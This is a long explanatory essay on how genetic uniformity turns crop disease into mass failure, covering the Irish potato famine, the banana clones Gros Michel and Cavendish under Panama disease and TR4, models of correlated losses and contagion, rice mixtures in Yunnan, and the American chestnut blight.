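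None of this evidence comes from controlled trials, so the Lumper may have been somewhat more susceptible to blight than the Apple or the Cup, another common variety. Such a trial would still be possible. Scientists in Edinburgh grew the Lumper beside other old varieties and modern ones in 1991, but they measured the dry matter in the tubers rather than resistance to blight.

European potatoes lacked genes for blight resistance. They descended from a narrow selection of Andean plants, so a farmer could grow a dozen varieties without getting a useful resistance gene in any of them. William Brown's objection to simply counting corn varieties also applies to Irish potatoes. Breeders began to add resistance genes only in the early twentieth century, from *Solanum demissum*, a wild Mexican relative.

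In about 1846 a farmer in County Antrim planted two potatoes he had found in a barrel of Dutch flax seed. They became the Skerry Blue, a variety Irish farmers later valued for its resistance to blight. Some resistance evidently existed in Europe, but two tubers could not replace a national crop in time. In 1970, by contrast, American seed companies already had resistant lines to go back to.

Resistance genes would not have solved the problem permanently either. *Tracing modern breeding introgressions in European potato* (2026) notes that the pathogen soon overcame one group of them, *R3a/b*, after breeders put it into varieties such as Pentland Dell. A resistant variety in 1845 would have protected Irish farmers' crops for a time, perhaps several years, before they needed another.

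### From crop failure to famine

The table gives rough estimates from Vanhaute and colleagues of how much people relied on potatoes, how much of the crop they lost, and how far the death rate in 1847 exceeded its usual level.

| Region | Potatoes eaten per person per day | Crop lost in 1845 | Crop lost in 1846 | Death rate in 1847 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | 30% | 88% | more than tripled |
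| Scottish Highlands | nearly as much as Ireland | no estimate | 80% | limited rise, over by early 1847 |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | no estimate | 47% | up by two-fifths |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | up by 32% |
| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | up by 30% |

Belgium lost almost as large a share of its crop in 1845 as Ireland did in 1846. It had perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 excess deaths between 1846 and 1848, about 1 percent of its population, while Ireland lost about 12 percent. The Irish figure is an informed guess, because nobody registered deaths at the time. Zadoks gives a much lower estimate of about 600,000 deaths, which would still be several times the Belgian rate.

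Much of the difference is due to diet. If people had cut their potato consumption in proportion to the crop loss, the average Belgian would have gone without about half a kilogram a day after the 1845 harvest, and the average Irish person without about 1.8 kilograms a day after the 1846 harvest. Belgians mostly got through the first year, and their death rate rose sharply only after half the rye crop also failed in 1846.

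The Scottish Highlands suffered less than Ireland, even though people there ate nearly as many potatoes and lost nearly as much of the crop. The historian T. M. Devine's explanation, as summarised by Vanhaute and colleagues, is that fewer people were at risk, they depended less on a single crop, and they could go to the industrial Lowlands for temporary work. Highland landlords, who had a good income from sheep, also mostly provided food, jobs and lower rents, and the Free Church of Scotland organised help. Some landlords evicted tenants, but they were more likely than Irish landlords to pay for them to emigrate.

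Irish landlords had let much of their land to middlemen and tenant farmers, who sublet tiny plots to labourers known as cottiers. Average income in Ireland was about half that of the rest of the United Kingdom. Poor families in Belgium or Prussia who could not afford rye might switch to potatoes, but the Irish poor were already eating potatoes, the cheapest food available, and had nothing cheaper to switch to when the crop failed.

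The government first offered paid work on public projects, which employed 700,000 people at their peak in spring 1847. The wages were too low, the projects often missed the neediest, and hungry, badly clothed people had to work outdoors in winter. Soup kitchens then fed three million people a day, and mortality seemed to fall while they were open. But when food prices dropped that summer, the government decided that Irish taxpayers and their workhouses could handle any further relief. About a quarter of the famine's excess deaths occurred in workhouses. Anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the land to qualify for relief, and with it the means to grow food the next year.

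Historians disagree about how many deaths a better policy could have prevented. Some think the shortage was too large for any government of the time to handle. The soup kitchens are evidence against the strongest version of this view, because they reached more than a third of the population within months. The blight largely spared the 1847 crop, yet people continued to die in large numbers. Some of these deaths were unavoidable, since the 1846 harvest had left few potatoes to plant and the blight returned in 1848. But Ó Gráda concludes that the government's determination to save money and make the Irish pay for the crisis must have increased the death rate.

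The effect of food exports is harder to judge. Ireland normally sent grain and meat to England, and the British government kept trade open during the famine. Belgium banned food exports in September 1845, and its grain imports doubled and then trebled. But the Netherlands did not stop exports, and its death rate rose by about as much as Belgium's. A ban would have kept more food in Ireland, but people without money would still have needed wages or relief to get any of it. Prussia had a similar problem. Its eastern provinces, where large estates produced grain for export, had the country's highest excess mortality even though they grew more food than they needed.

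Ireland as a whole therefore had a fair variety of crops, but a cottier's family had only one. Planting grain would not have solved this, because the family's plot was tiny and cereals provide far fewer calories per acre than potatoes. The family needed more land or an income that did not depend on potatoes. Even a second income could fail at the same time as the potato crop. Many poor families in Flanders both farmed and made linen, but the linen trade was also in crisis in the 1840s, and the linen districts had the highest death rates in Belgium.

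## The replacement of one banana clone by another

The bananas in international trade are clones, as Irish potatoes were in the 1840s. Until about 1960, nearly all of them were one variety, Gros Michel. A soil fungus that causes Panama disease destroyed Gros Michel plantations over roughly sixty years, and the fruit companies switched to Cavendish, a group of very similar varieties that the fungus did not harm. Another strain of the fungus, tropical race 4 (TR4), now kills Cavendish. Ecuador, the largest exporter, confirmed its first case in December 2025.

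### Why bananas are hard to breed

Wild bananas are full of hard seeds. Gros Michel and Cavendish have almost none because their cells contain three sets of chromosomes instead of two. A plant has to divide its chromosomes evenly to make pollen and egg cells, which is not possible with three sets, so most of the pollen and eggs fail. The fruit develops without fertilisation. Growers start new plants from suckers, which are shoots from the banana's underground stem, or from plantlets that laboratories raise from tissue.

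Banana breeders work with plants that rarely set seed, often cross them with wild relatives, and then wait for the few seedlings to bear fruit. By 2000 they had produced hybrids that resisted Panama disease, but Ploetz reported in *Panama Disease* (2000) that these generally lacked the flavour of existing varieties or did not store and travel as well.

### How the fungus kills a banana plant

The fungus, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*, enters through the root tips and reaches the xylem, the vessels that carry water up the plant. There it produces spores, which drift up with the water until they lodge against the perforated end of a vessel. The fungus grows through the perforations and makes new spores on the other side within two or three days. As it spreads, it cuts off the plant's water. The oldest leaves turn yellow and collapse first, then the younger ones, until the whole canopy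 is dead.

The pathologist C. H. Beckman and his colleagues observed this in Gros Michel and a resistant Cavendish variety infected with race 1, the strain that caused the Gros Michel epidemics. In the Cavendish plants, gels formed in the infected vessels within 24 to 48 hours. Neighbouring cells then grew into the vessels, and the plant hardened the blockage with woody material, which trapped the spores. Ploetz notes that susceptible bananas also stop most root infections this way, but react too late to some. A single infection that gets past the roots can kill the plant.

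Once the fungus is in a field, it is almost impossible to remove. It forms tough resting spores and can live in weeds, so growers could not successfully replant Gros Michel on infested land for up to 30 years. In South Africa, fumigating the soil with methyl bromide helped for only three years before the fungus returned. Infected suckers usually look healthy, so growers can bring the disease into a clean field by planting them.

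### Sixty years of moving to clean land

The first report of the disease came from Australia in 1876. Plantation overseers in Costa Rica and Panama noticed it in the mid-1890s, and an outbreak in Panama's Bocas del Toro region gave it its name. By 1910, planters had abandoned about 8,000 hectares in each of the two countries.

The United Fruit Company, which had a near-monopoly on bananas in the United States, spread its plantations over several countries so that a storm, flood or strike in one would not interrupt the supply. This offered much less protection against Panama disease, because all the plantations grew Gros Michel and the company kept moving workers, tools and planting stock among them.

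For decades United responded mainly by clearing more forest. As the disease spread, the typical life of a plantation fell from between 15 and 20 years to less than five. Exports held up for a while, but production on Panama's Atlantic coast had ended by the late 1920s. The disease caused real losses, but United also held enormous reserves of unused land, and Central American critics suspected that the disease was a pretext for acquiring land.

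The best figures for losses come from the last decades of the Gros Michel trade. Ploetz puts the loss in the Ulúa Valley of Honduras at 30,000 hectares between 1940 and 1960. This total is plausible, since yearly figures from R. H. Stover, a United Fruit plant pathologist, add up to at least 23,000 hectares for the same valley. Growers lost an entire operation of 4,000 hectares in Suriname within eight years, and 6,000 hectares around Quepos in Costa Rica within twelve years.

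Establishing a hectare of bananas cost $2,000 to $5,000, so replanting the area lost in the Ulúa Valley would have cost $60 million to $150 million. Ploetz (2005), in *Panama Disease*, estimates the trade's losses up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars. This estimate leaves out unemployment and abandoned villages. *Going Bananas?*, a page on a website about the disease, attributes the $2.3 billion to an epidemic in the 1950s, but the estimate also covers earlier decades. According to Soluri (2005), in *Altered Landscapes and Transformed Livelihoods*, small farmers in Honduras could stay and grow bananas after a company moved on, but without its railway and ships they had no way to sell them abroad.

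United also tried to treat the soil with lime, fertiliser and irrigation, but none of these worked reliably. Between 1945 and 1955 the company flooded more than 10,000 hectares in Panama and Honduras, keeping fields under about a metre of water for months to drown the fungus. Flooding killed most of the fungus but even more of the soil microbes that compete with it, and the fungus soon recolonised the fields.

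### The switch to Cavendish

United's researchers had found a solution about forty years before the company used it. In the early 1920s they tested more than 150 varieties in a secret island nursery and identified two productive, resistant Cavendish types, Valery and Lacatan. The company shelved the project because the fruit bruised easily.

Gros Michel has a thick skin, so workers could load whole bunches onto trains and ships without packaging. American wholesalers knew how to ripen it, and United thought customers would reject anything else. The company's purchasing rules discouraged growers from trying alternatives. Soluri describes an interwar contract under which Honduran growers could sell the company only unblemished Gros Michel, in bunches of at least seven hands (clusters of fruit). A farmer who grew disease-resistant bananas would have had nobody to export them.

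Standard Fruit, a much smaller competitor with little land of its own, worked out how to ship Cavendish in boxes in the early 1950s. United did not switch to Cavendish until 1962, although its profits had fallen from $35 million in 1950 to less than $5 million in 1956. Cavendish required a different supply chain. Packing plants had to cut the bunches into hands, wash off the latex, apply fungicide and box the fruit, which usually reached port within 48 hours of harvest.

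Corn farmers bought new seed every spring, which made T cytoplasm easy to replace. A banana plantation stays in the ground for years, so changing the variety meant digging up plants that were still producing and rebuilding the packing and shipping. Corn blight also forced the industry to act within a season, while Panama disease spread slowly enough that, for decades, clearing more forest seemed cheaper than changing the banana.

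After the 1970 blight, seed companies replaced only corn's shared cytoplasm and kept its many hybrids, whereas banana exporters replaced one clone entirely with a group of near-copies of another. They planted the new bananas on land where race 1 was still present. The exporters then largely stopped research on Panama disease because it no longer affected their crop.

### A different strain

Growers assumed that Cavendish was highly resistant because it had thrived for decades in soil that killed Gros Michel. It was highly resistant to race 1, but in the early 1990s the disease destroyed Cavendish on new plantations in Sumatra and peninsular Malaysia meant to supply Japan and the Middle East.

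*Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4* (2023), a notice from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO), dates the identification of TR4 to 1992. *The origin and current situation of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense* (Maymon, Sela and colleagues, 2020) puts its first detection in South-East Asia about twenty years earlier. The two dates can both be right, since the fungus could have been killing bananas for some time before anyone recognised it as a separate strain.

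Genetic evidence indicates that TR4 did not arise from race 1, unlike race T of the corn fungus, which arose from race O. *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence*, a comparison of many strains' genomes, found that the race 4 strains that infect Cavendish share an evolutionary origin distinct from that of race 1. Earlier work had shown that the banana fungus arose at least three times, and that one branch is more closely related to a melon pathogen than to the other banana strains. Race 1 therefore did not evolve to overcome Cavendish. The exporters' new clone happened to be susceptible to a different lineage that lived in another part of the world.

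The race labels are inconsistent, though. Munhoz and colleagues (2024), in *Fusarium Tropical Race 4 in Latin America and the Caribbean*, explain that some strains attack Cavendish only in the subtropics, and that pathologists call these strains race 4 there but race 1 in the tropics. This makes it hard to draw a clear family tree for all of race 4. The conclusion is safer for TR4, the strain that matters most to exporters, because it is a single clonal lineage.

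Researchers only partly understand how TR4 overcomes Cavendish. The fungus produces a burst of nitric oxide during infection, and the review *Fungal pathogens of plants* reports that knocking out two genes for making the gas considerably weakened it. Researchers disagree about where other virulence genes are. The genome comparison found them attached to the ends of ordinary chromosomes and found no separate "accessory" chromosome, but *Accessory Chromosome Contributes to Virulence of Banana Infecting Fusarium oxysporum* (Dijkstra, van Westerhoven and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of TR4's virulence to one.

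### Where TR4 has reached

TR4 spread through South-East Asia and to Australia, then to South Asia, the Middle East and Mozambique. Munhoz and colleagues counted 23 affected countries in 2024, up from 16 in 2018. Three more have since reported it, which makes at least 26.

EPPO's *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026) covers Ecuador, where the first suspected outbreak was on a seven-hectare farm. Two EPPO notices titled *First report of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense tropical race 4* cover Nepal (2026) and Bangladesh. The table combines these reports with figures from Munhoz and colleagues for the other Latin American countries.

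| Country | First detected | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | August 2019 | 20 export farms by 2024 |
| Peru | 2021 | over 400 small farms by 2024 |
| Venezuela | 2023 | three states, in plantains as well as bananas |
| Nepal | June 2024 | two provinces |
| Bangladesh | early 2025 | five districts |
| Ecuador | September 2025, confirmed in December | two neighbouring properties by July 2026 |

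Ecuador has the most to lose. Bananas and plantains earn it about $3.8 billion a year, or 15.4 percent of its non-oil exports, according to *Resultados de la vigilancia fitosanitaria del período abril* (Comunidad Andina, 2025). The government declared a six-month emergency and said it had contained the outbreak, according to an alert from the secretariat of the international plant-protection treaty (IPPC, 2025). In July 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan* (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026) reported another case on a property bordering the first farm.

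By September the authorities were still monitoring only these two outbreaks, according to Agualongo Cruz (2026, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*). This is encouraging, but it is too early to say that containment has worked, because Munhoz and colleagues cite evidence that the fungus can be present for three or four years before anyone detects the first outbreak. The specialist Freddy Magdama also criticised Ecuador's containment and warned that El Niño could speed up the spread, in an interview with Zumba (2026, *Freddy Magdama*).

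He might worry about the weather because of what happened in Peru. Floods followed a cyclone there in March 2023, and the number of new outbreaks rose from nine in April to 50 in July. Farms in the affected region average about a hectare and share irrigation canals, so one farmer can do little to keep out a neighbour's contaminated water.

### Bananas outside the export trade

Cavendish makes up nearly 50 percent of the world's bananas. It dominates exports, which are only 16 percent of the total, and also supplies many cities in producing countries. If almost all exports are Cavendish, about two-thirds of the Cavendish crop stays in the country where it was grown.

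The other half includes plantains, cooking bananas and many local dessert varieties, so TR4 does not threaten every banana equally. But this diversity protects people less than one might expect from the number of varieties. *Navigating Fusarium wilt of bananas* (Rouard, Blomme and colleagues, 2026) lists Gros Michel and the locally important Silk and Pome types as highly susceptible. Most but not all of the plantains in field tests resisted TR4, and Venezuela has already found infected plantains.

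### Quarantine, new varieties and added genes

Governments try first to keep the fungus out. Panama does not have TR4, but its officials practised their response in Bocas del Toro in July 2026, according to Newsroom Panama's *Fungus That Threatens Banana Plantations* (2026). When governments find an outbreak, they destroy the plants and restrict movement and replanting. Quarantine can delay the spread, but it cannot restore infested land. In The Star's *FAO scientists warn banana disease remains major threat to plantations worldwide* (2026), Victor Prada of the UN's World Banana Forum said that growers have no effective control once TR4 is established.

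A more lasting solution is a banana that can grow in infested soil. Researchers in Taiwan raised millions of Cavendish plantlets from tissue culture and looked for useful mutations among them. Some of the plants they selected are partly resistant in the field. Because these are still Cavendish bananas, exporters can handle them much like ordinary ones.

Rouard and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that had tested 170 samples from the world's largest banana collection, in Belgium, and chose 37 that resisted TR4. Nine of these are wild bananas, useful mainly for breeding. The results are promising but not very consistent. One plantain was resistant in the Philippines and highly resistant in China but susceptible in India. In one Chinese study, 37 percent of the bananas did worse in the field than in the greenhouse. Growers would therefore need local trials before planting any of the chosen bananas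 on a large scale.

Genetic modification can add resistance to Cavendish directly, which could avoid some of the difficulties of breeding. In 2017 James Dale's group at Queensland University of Technology reported a three-year trial in infested soil in northern Australia. Two modified lines stayed free of disease, while at least two-thirds of the unmodified plants died or became infected. One line had *RGA2*, a gene from a resistant wild banana, and the other had a gene from a nematode worm. Australian regulators approved an *RGA2* line, QCAV-4, for cultivation and food in February 2024. Cavendish has its own, less active versions of *RGA2*. Dale's group suggested using gene editing to make them more active, which would avoid adding a foreign gene.

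The trial is good evidence that the gene works, at least in one place for three years. It is weaker evidence that the gene would keep working for the decades growers would rely on it. The fungus might overcome the gene, as potato blight overcame *R3a/b*, and a plantation of QCAV-4 would be just as uniform as one of ordinary Cavendish. Combining several kinds of resistance would probably be safer.

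Growers could also mix varieties or crops. In the Gros Michel era, small farmers who grew bananas among other crops, away from the big plantations, often kept producing for longer. Their isolation may partly explain this, and a susceptible banana can still die in infested soil whatever grows beside it. Mixing would at best slow the spread, and it suits local markets better than exporters, who need large volumes of uniform fruit.

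### Why exporters stay with one clone

Exporters now depend on Cavendish much as United depended on Gros Michel. *What is Panama Disease?* describes Cavendish as inferior in taste and size to the banana it replaced, but companies rebuilt their whole transport chain around it. A shipment of one clone ripens predictably under one set of conditions and arrives looking the way supermarkets expect. A second variety might need different packing, temperatures and ripening times, and it would have to sell at a similar price to Cavendish, which is already among the cheapest fruits in the shop.

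A company that introduced a new banana would bear all the cost and get only part of the benefit, like a seed company that went back to detasselling on its own. It would have a stronger reason to switch if TR4 were about to destroy its supply. Munhoz and colleagues think shoppers are unlikely to see bananas disappear, because the disease spreads slowly and plenty of soil is still uncontaminated. The danger is more immediate for small growers. Some in northern Peru have already given up bananas for rice and maize, and the soil they disturb can carry the fungus into canals and onto their neighbours' farms.

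## How uniformity turns separate losses into one large loss

Farmers lose part of their crop to disease in most years, whether or not the crop is uniform. When fields differ in their weaknesses, the losses tend to fall on different fields in different years and roughly even out across a country. A shared weakness makes many fields fail in the same year. Such failures are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than independent failures would.

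Failures can be correlated for two reasons. In a common-cause failure, one fault or shock hits many units directly, as when a late frost kills the blossom in every orchard in a valley. In contagion, each failed unit makes others more likely to fail, as when a blighted field spreads spores to neighbouring fields. The remedies also differ, because destroying the first infected plants can slow a contagious disease, but cutting down frozen trees does not protect the rest of the orchard.

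Crop epidemics usually combine a shared weakness with contagion. In 1970, most American cornfields shared the fault of T cytoplasm, and damp weather favoured the disease across whole regions at once. But the fungus still had to spread north from field to field. Panama disease combined the two in the same way on United Fruit's banana plantations.

### The same average loss with a wider spread

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate without contagion. Suppose a country has n fields of equal size, and each fails completely with probability p in a given year. The correlation between any two fields is r, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or survive together.

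Score each field 1 if it fails and 0 if it survives. The variance of one field's score is p(1 − p), and the covariance of any two different fields is r × p(1 − p). The failed share of the country is the sum of the scores divided by n, so its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, which gives:

variance of the failed share = p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

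The expected loss is p for every value of r. The table shows the results for 100 fields, each with a 5 percent chance of failing.

| Correlation r | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance that every field fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.2 percentage points | about 1 in 10^130 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 12.1 percentage points | depends on the source of the correlation |
| 1 | 5% | 21.8 percentage points | 1 in 20 |

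If the fields fail independently, the country rarely loses more than 10 percent of its crop in a year. If they always fail together, it loses the whole crop in one year out of 20 on average, and nothing in the other years.

For r = 0.3, the same standard deviation can go with very different chances of total loss. Suppose that in 30 percent of years all the fields fail or survive together, and in the remaining years they fail or survive independently. The correlation is then exactly 0.3, and the chance of losing everything is 0.3 × 5 percent, or 1.5 percent a year. But if the risk varies more gradually between mild and bad years (following a beta distribution), the same correlation gives a total loss only about once in 190,000 years. The chance of total loss therefore depends heavily on whether a shared weakness makes bad years somewhat worse or can destroy the whole crop at once.

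Adding more fields hardly reduces the variation in average loss, because the 1/n term shrinks but the term with r remains. At r = 0.3, the standard deviation stays above 11.9 points even with a million fields, and the average loss across a hundred fields varies about as much as it would across three independent ones. For the same reason, buying hybrids from several companies gave farmers little protection in 1970. The calculation also applies to the errors of several AI systems.

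The correlation between losses in American corn fields in 1970 was far below r = 1, because the western drought protected much of the susceptible crop from the blight. Greater genetic diversity would have reduced only the part of the correlation that came from shared genes. A drought or flood can damage neighbouring fields together, whatever their cytoplasm.

### Contagion in a partly susceptible crop

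The formula holds each field's risk fixed at p. With a contagious disease, uniformity can also raise that risk, because each infected field has more susceptible neighbours to infect.

The usual measure of how well a disease spreads is the basic reproductive number, R0. Mikaberidze, Mundt and Bonhoeffer (2014), in *The effect of spatial scales on the reproductive fitness of plant pathogens*, define it as the average number of new infections that one infection causes in a susceptible population. A disease spreads if R0 is above 1 and eventually dies out if it is below 1.

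The infected unit can be a patch of leaf, a plant or a whole field. Murray-Watson and Cunniffe (2022), in *How the epidemiology of disease-resistant and disease-tolerant varieties affects grower behaviour*, modelled a tomato virus with fields as the units and two varieties to choose from. In a model of this kind, each variety contributes to the overall reproductive number in proportion to its share of the fields. If one variety is fully resistant it contributes nothing, which leaves:

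R = R0 × s

Here s is the susceptible share of fields. With an illustrative R0 of 5 and 85 percent of fields susceptible, each infected field infects 4.25 others at the start of the epidemic. Replacing enough seed to lower the share to 50 percent reduces this to 2.5, so the disease still spreads, but more slowly. It would die out only if less than 20 percent of fields were susceptible.

Slowing the disease can still help a great deal. Starting from one infected field, the epidemic takes between six and seven generations to reach 10,000 new fields at R = 4.25, and about ten at R = 2.5. If a generation lasts ten days, as Doyle estimated for the blight fungus, the difference is about five weeks. The 1971 yields suggest that a delay that long could save much of a field's crop.

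Replacing seed does less against a disease that spreads very fast. Mikaberidze and colleagues estimated R0 for wheat stripe rust from experiments at two sites, where researchers infected small patches of wheat and measured how much leaf became diseased at increasing distances. The estimates for a very large field were 38 and 65. They are based on infected leaf tissue rather than whole fields, so they are not directly comparable with the 5 above, but they show how high R0 can be. With an R0 of 50, the disease would die out only if less than 2 percent of the crop were susceptible. Cutting the susceptible share from 85 to 50 percent would slow its exponential growth by 14 percent, compared with 37 percent when R0 is 5.

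All this assumes even mixing, meaning an infected field is equally likely to infect any other field in the country, but spores mostly land close by. In the stripe rust model, R0 rose steeply as a field got bigger and then levelled off, with most of the change over the first 30 metres or so. R0 was also lower in long, narrow fields than in square ones, because more of the spores landed outside.

The arrangement of susceptible fields therefore matters as well as their number. If half the country plants only susceptible seed and the other half only resistant seed, the national share of susceptible seed is 50 percent, but R is still 5 within the susceptible half. Mixing the two kinds throughout the country would slow the disease more.

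A resistant field also protects its neighbours, because it passes on less of the disease. In Murray-Watson and Cunniffe's model, this weakens the incentive to buy resistant seed, since growers who plant cheaper susceptible seed get some of the protection free. When growers chose according to profit, resistant seed almost never took over completely. Tolerant varieties keep most of their yield while infected, so they benefit the growers who plant them but go on spreading the disease to neighbouring fields.

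### Why large uniform areas favour new races

The same threshold helps explain why a new race can suddenly do well. Suppose a mutation lets a fungus attack one type of corn that previously resisted it, with an R0 of 5 on that type. If the type covers 10 percent of the fields, R is 0.5 and the new race disappears, probably before anyone notices. If the type covers 85 percent, the same mutation can start an epidemic. This only roughly describes race T, which could also live on normal corn, but without its special advantage.

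A large crop also gives a virulent mutant more chances to appear because it can support more of the fungus. The National Research Council points out that the fungus has to overcome only one genotype in a uniform crop, but several in a mixed one. A resistant variety "breaks down" when a new strain of the fungus can overcome its resistance. The plant itself is unchanged and still resists the old strains, so the new strain has little competition. The danger is greatest with wind-borne diseases. A new race of a soil fungus may stay in one field for decades if seed does not carry it.

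Planting several resistance genes makes the fungus's task harder, but it could in principle favour a strain that defeats all of them. Clin, Grognard and colleagues (2022), in *Host mixtures for plant disease control*, modelled a mixture of n varieties in equal shares, each with a different resistance gene. To attack k of the varieties, a strain needs k virulence genes, and each one reduces its transmission by a fraction c. Its reproductive number when the disease is rare is then:

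(k/n) × R × (1 − c)^k

The first factor increases with the number of varieties a strain attacks, while the last one decreases. With R = 5 and c = 0.3, the most successful strain attacks three varieties, if there are that many. Its reproductive number falls from 3.5 in a uniform crop to 2.45 with two varieties, 1.7 with three and 1.3 with four. Clin and colleagues say about five varieties are needed to eradicate the disease. The formula gives a reproductive number very slightly above 1 for five varieties, so six would be safer.

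They also considered immune priming, in which a failed attack by one strain temporarily strengthens a plant's defences against others. For a faster-spreading disease (R = 20) with a higher cost of virulence (c = 0.5), keeping infection below 10 percent required five varieties with priming instead of nine.

The main uncertainty is whether extra virulence genes make the fungus less fit. If they don't, a strain that attacks every variety has an R of 5 however many varieties farmers mix. Researchers have measured such losses of fitness in many fungi, viruses and other parasites, and race T seems to have had a disadvantage wherever T cytoplasm was absent. But the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt doubts that the loss always occurs in farming. He reviews the evidence in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001), a collection from the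 International Rice Research Institute (IRRI). In limited field observations, mixtures had not rapidly produced strains that could attack every variety, though neither models nor experiments had settled the question.

### When the lower average loss is the worse choice

A uniform crop can yield more on average and still be a bad choice. Suppose a country can grow either a diverse crop that loses 6 percent of its harvest every year, or a uniform one that loses 3 percent in 29 years out of 30 and 60 percent in the remaining year. The uniform crop's average loss is (29 × 3 + 60) ÷ 30, or 4.9 percent. A country that could cheaply store or import enough food to cover the bad year would do better with the uniform crop.

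Now suppose that people need 85 percent of a full harvest. The diverse crop always provides 94 percent. The uniform crop usually provides 97 percent, but in the bad year it provides 40 percent, which is 45 percentage points too little. Storing the whole surplus from four good years would cover the shortfall, if the stored harvest lasts that long and the bad year does not come first.

The American corn reserve covered the shortfall of 1970, but a 60 percent loss would have been nearly three times the reserve. Irish cottiers could not build a reserve, because potatoes don't keep for years and the families had little else to save.

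Even without a fixed minimum, large losses usually do disproportionate harm. If each halving of the harvest is equally bad, which is a common assumption, the uniform crop is equivalent to a steady annual loss of 5.8 percent and is still slightly better than the diverse one. If harm is instead inversely proportional to the harvest, so that half a harvest is twice as bad as a full one, the uniform crop is equivalent to a steady annual loss of 7.4 percent and is clearly worse.

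The comparison also assumes that everyone knows how often the bad year comes. If it comes more often than once in 19 years, rather than once in 30, the uniform crop loses more even on average. A decade without a disaster does little to show which rate is right, because it has a 71 percent chance of happening if the risk is one in 30 a year and a 58 percent chance if it is one in 19. T cytoplasm had been in wide use for only about a decade before 1970, so its good record was weak evidence that it was safe.

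### Field trials of mixtures

The best-known test of crop mixtures took place in Yunnan, China, where a fungus causes a serious disease called rice blast. Farmers there grew hybrid rice, which was fairly resistant, and glutinous (sticky) rice, which was highly susceptible. Zhu Youyong and colleagues describe the work in another chapter of the IRRI collection.

In their first attempt, they planted different varieties in adjacent small fields, but the susceptible plots still became badly diseased. Farmers at a second site had much better results planting single rows of glutinous rice between groups of four rows of hybrid rice, a layout some local farmers had used since about 1983.

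In 1998 the researchers extended the farmers' method to all 812 hectares of rice fields in five townships. At each of 15 survey sites, they divided a field into one plot of the mixture and one plot of each variety alone. The next year they covered 3,342 hectares in ten townships, and some farmers planted six rows of hybrid rice for every row of glutinous rice.

In 1998, blast on the grain heads of the glutinous rice was 94 to 99 percent less severe in the mixtures than in plots of glutinous rice alone, and the 1999 results were similar. The hybrids also had 1 to 25 percent less blast in 1998 and an average of 59 percent less in 1999. By the second year, farmers in the area no longer needed to spray the leaves against blast. Depending on the varieties, mixed fields yielded 826 to 917 kilograms more rice per hectare than fields of hybrid rice alone.

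The disease results are strong because each comparison was within a single field and the effect held across two seasons and two counties. They may understate the benefit, since spores could blow from the pure plots into the mixed ones. The yield results are harder to interpret because the farmers added the glutinous rows without removing any hybrid plants, so some of the extra rice came from growing more plants on the same land.

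Rice Today, IRRI's magazine, reports another source of extra yield in a 2001 trial in Sichuan. The mixtures yielded 0.5 to 1 ton more per hectare than hybrid rice alone, even though drought kept blast low. A rainstorm flattened the glutinous rice planted by itself but not the glutinous rice in the mixtures.

Mundt reports that researchers broadly agree that mixtures reduce disease mainly because plants of the same type are farther apart, so fewer spores reach a plant they can infect. Priming and changes in the air around the plants may also help. The failure of the first Yunnan design fits the main explanation, because susceptible plants were still surrounded by others like them within each small plot.

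Most mixtures have more modest effects. Across 103 publications on twelve crops, mixtures reduced disease by about 24 percent and increased yield by about 4 percent on average. Severity fell by 52 percent for rice blast but only 11 percent for powdery mildew on wheat. Yunnan's farmers combined a very susceptible rice with a much more resistant one, which probably explains their better results. In pooled trials on wheat stripe rust, mixtures helped more where the disease was intense, according to a European Commission summary.

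Trials on small plots may also underestimate how much mixtures can reduce disease across a whole country. In East Germany, the share of the barley area planted with mixtures rose from zero in 1980 to 92 percent in 1990, and the severity of powdery mildew fell from 50 to 10 percent. This is only a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in farming could account for part of the fall.

Mixing varieties poses practical difficulties because the varieties need to ripen together and suit the same buyers. Yunnan's farmers could alternate two very different kinds of rice because they harvested by hand. Farmers who use machines need varieties that are more alike. This is possible with wheat, and mixtures covered about 6 percent of the Kansas wheat crop in 1998–99. Mixing was even easier with corn in 1971, because blended seed could combine two versions of the same hybrid that differed only in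 their cytoplasm.

### The American chestnut

Mixtures protect a crop only if some of the plants resist the disease. The American chestnut was a wild species with plenty of genetic variety, but almost none of its trees could survive one introduced fungus.

Chestnuts grew from Maine to Alabama and west to the Mississippi, and in some places they made up as much as 45 percent of the forest canopy, according to *Comparison of the transcriptomes of American chestnut (Castanea dentata) and Chinese chestnut*. The fungus *Cryphonectria parasitica* arrived from Asia on infected nursery trees, and observers first noticed the blight at the Bronx Zoo in 1904. It almost destroyed the species in less than half a century. *Transcriptome analysis reveals key genes involved in the resistance to Cryphonectria parasitica* estimates that it affected about 4 billion trees. Most of the remaining wild chestnuts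 are shoots from the bases of dead trees.

In the simple model of contagion, s was close to 1 for the American chestnut, as it was for T-cytoplasm corn. The trees differed in many other ways, so counting distinct genotypes would have made the forest look much safer than the cornfields. Protective genes existed on another continent, in Chinese and Japanese chestnuts, which are far more resistant to chestnut blight.

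Those genes have been hard to use. Unlike the corn seed companies, chestnut breeders had no resistant American version to return to, so they crossed American chestnuts with Asian ones. *European and American chestnuts*, a review of the threats to both species, describes more than a century of this breeding. The early programmes, at the USDA and at the Connecticut station where Donald Jones had developed the double cross, never produced a resistant tree with the American chestnut's growth and timber.

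One reason is that the resistance involves many genes. *Mapping QTLs for blight resistance and morpho-phenological traits in inter-species hybrid families* links it to 31 regions of DNA spread across all 12 chestnut chromosomes. Many of these regions overlap or lie beside regions that give Chinese chestnuts their different form, so breeding for resistance tends to produce trees that look more like Chinese chestnuts.

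## How crop monoculture became a comparison for computers and AI

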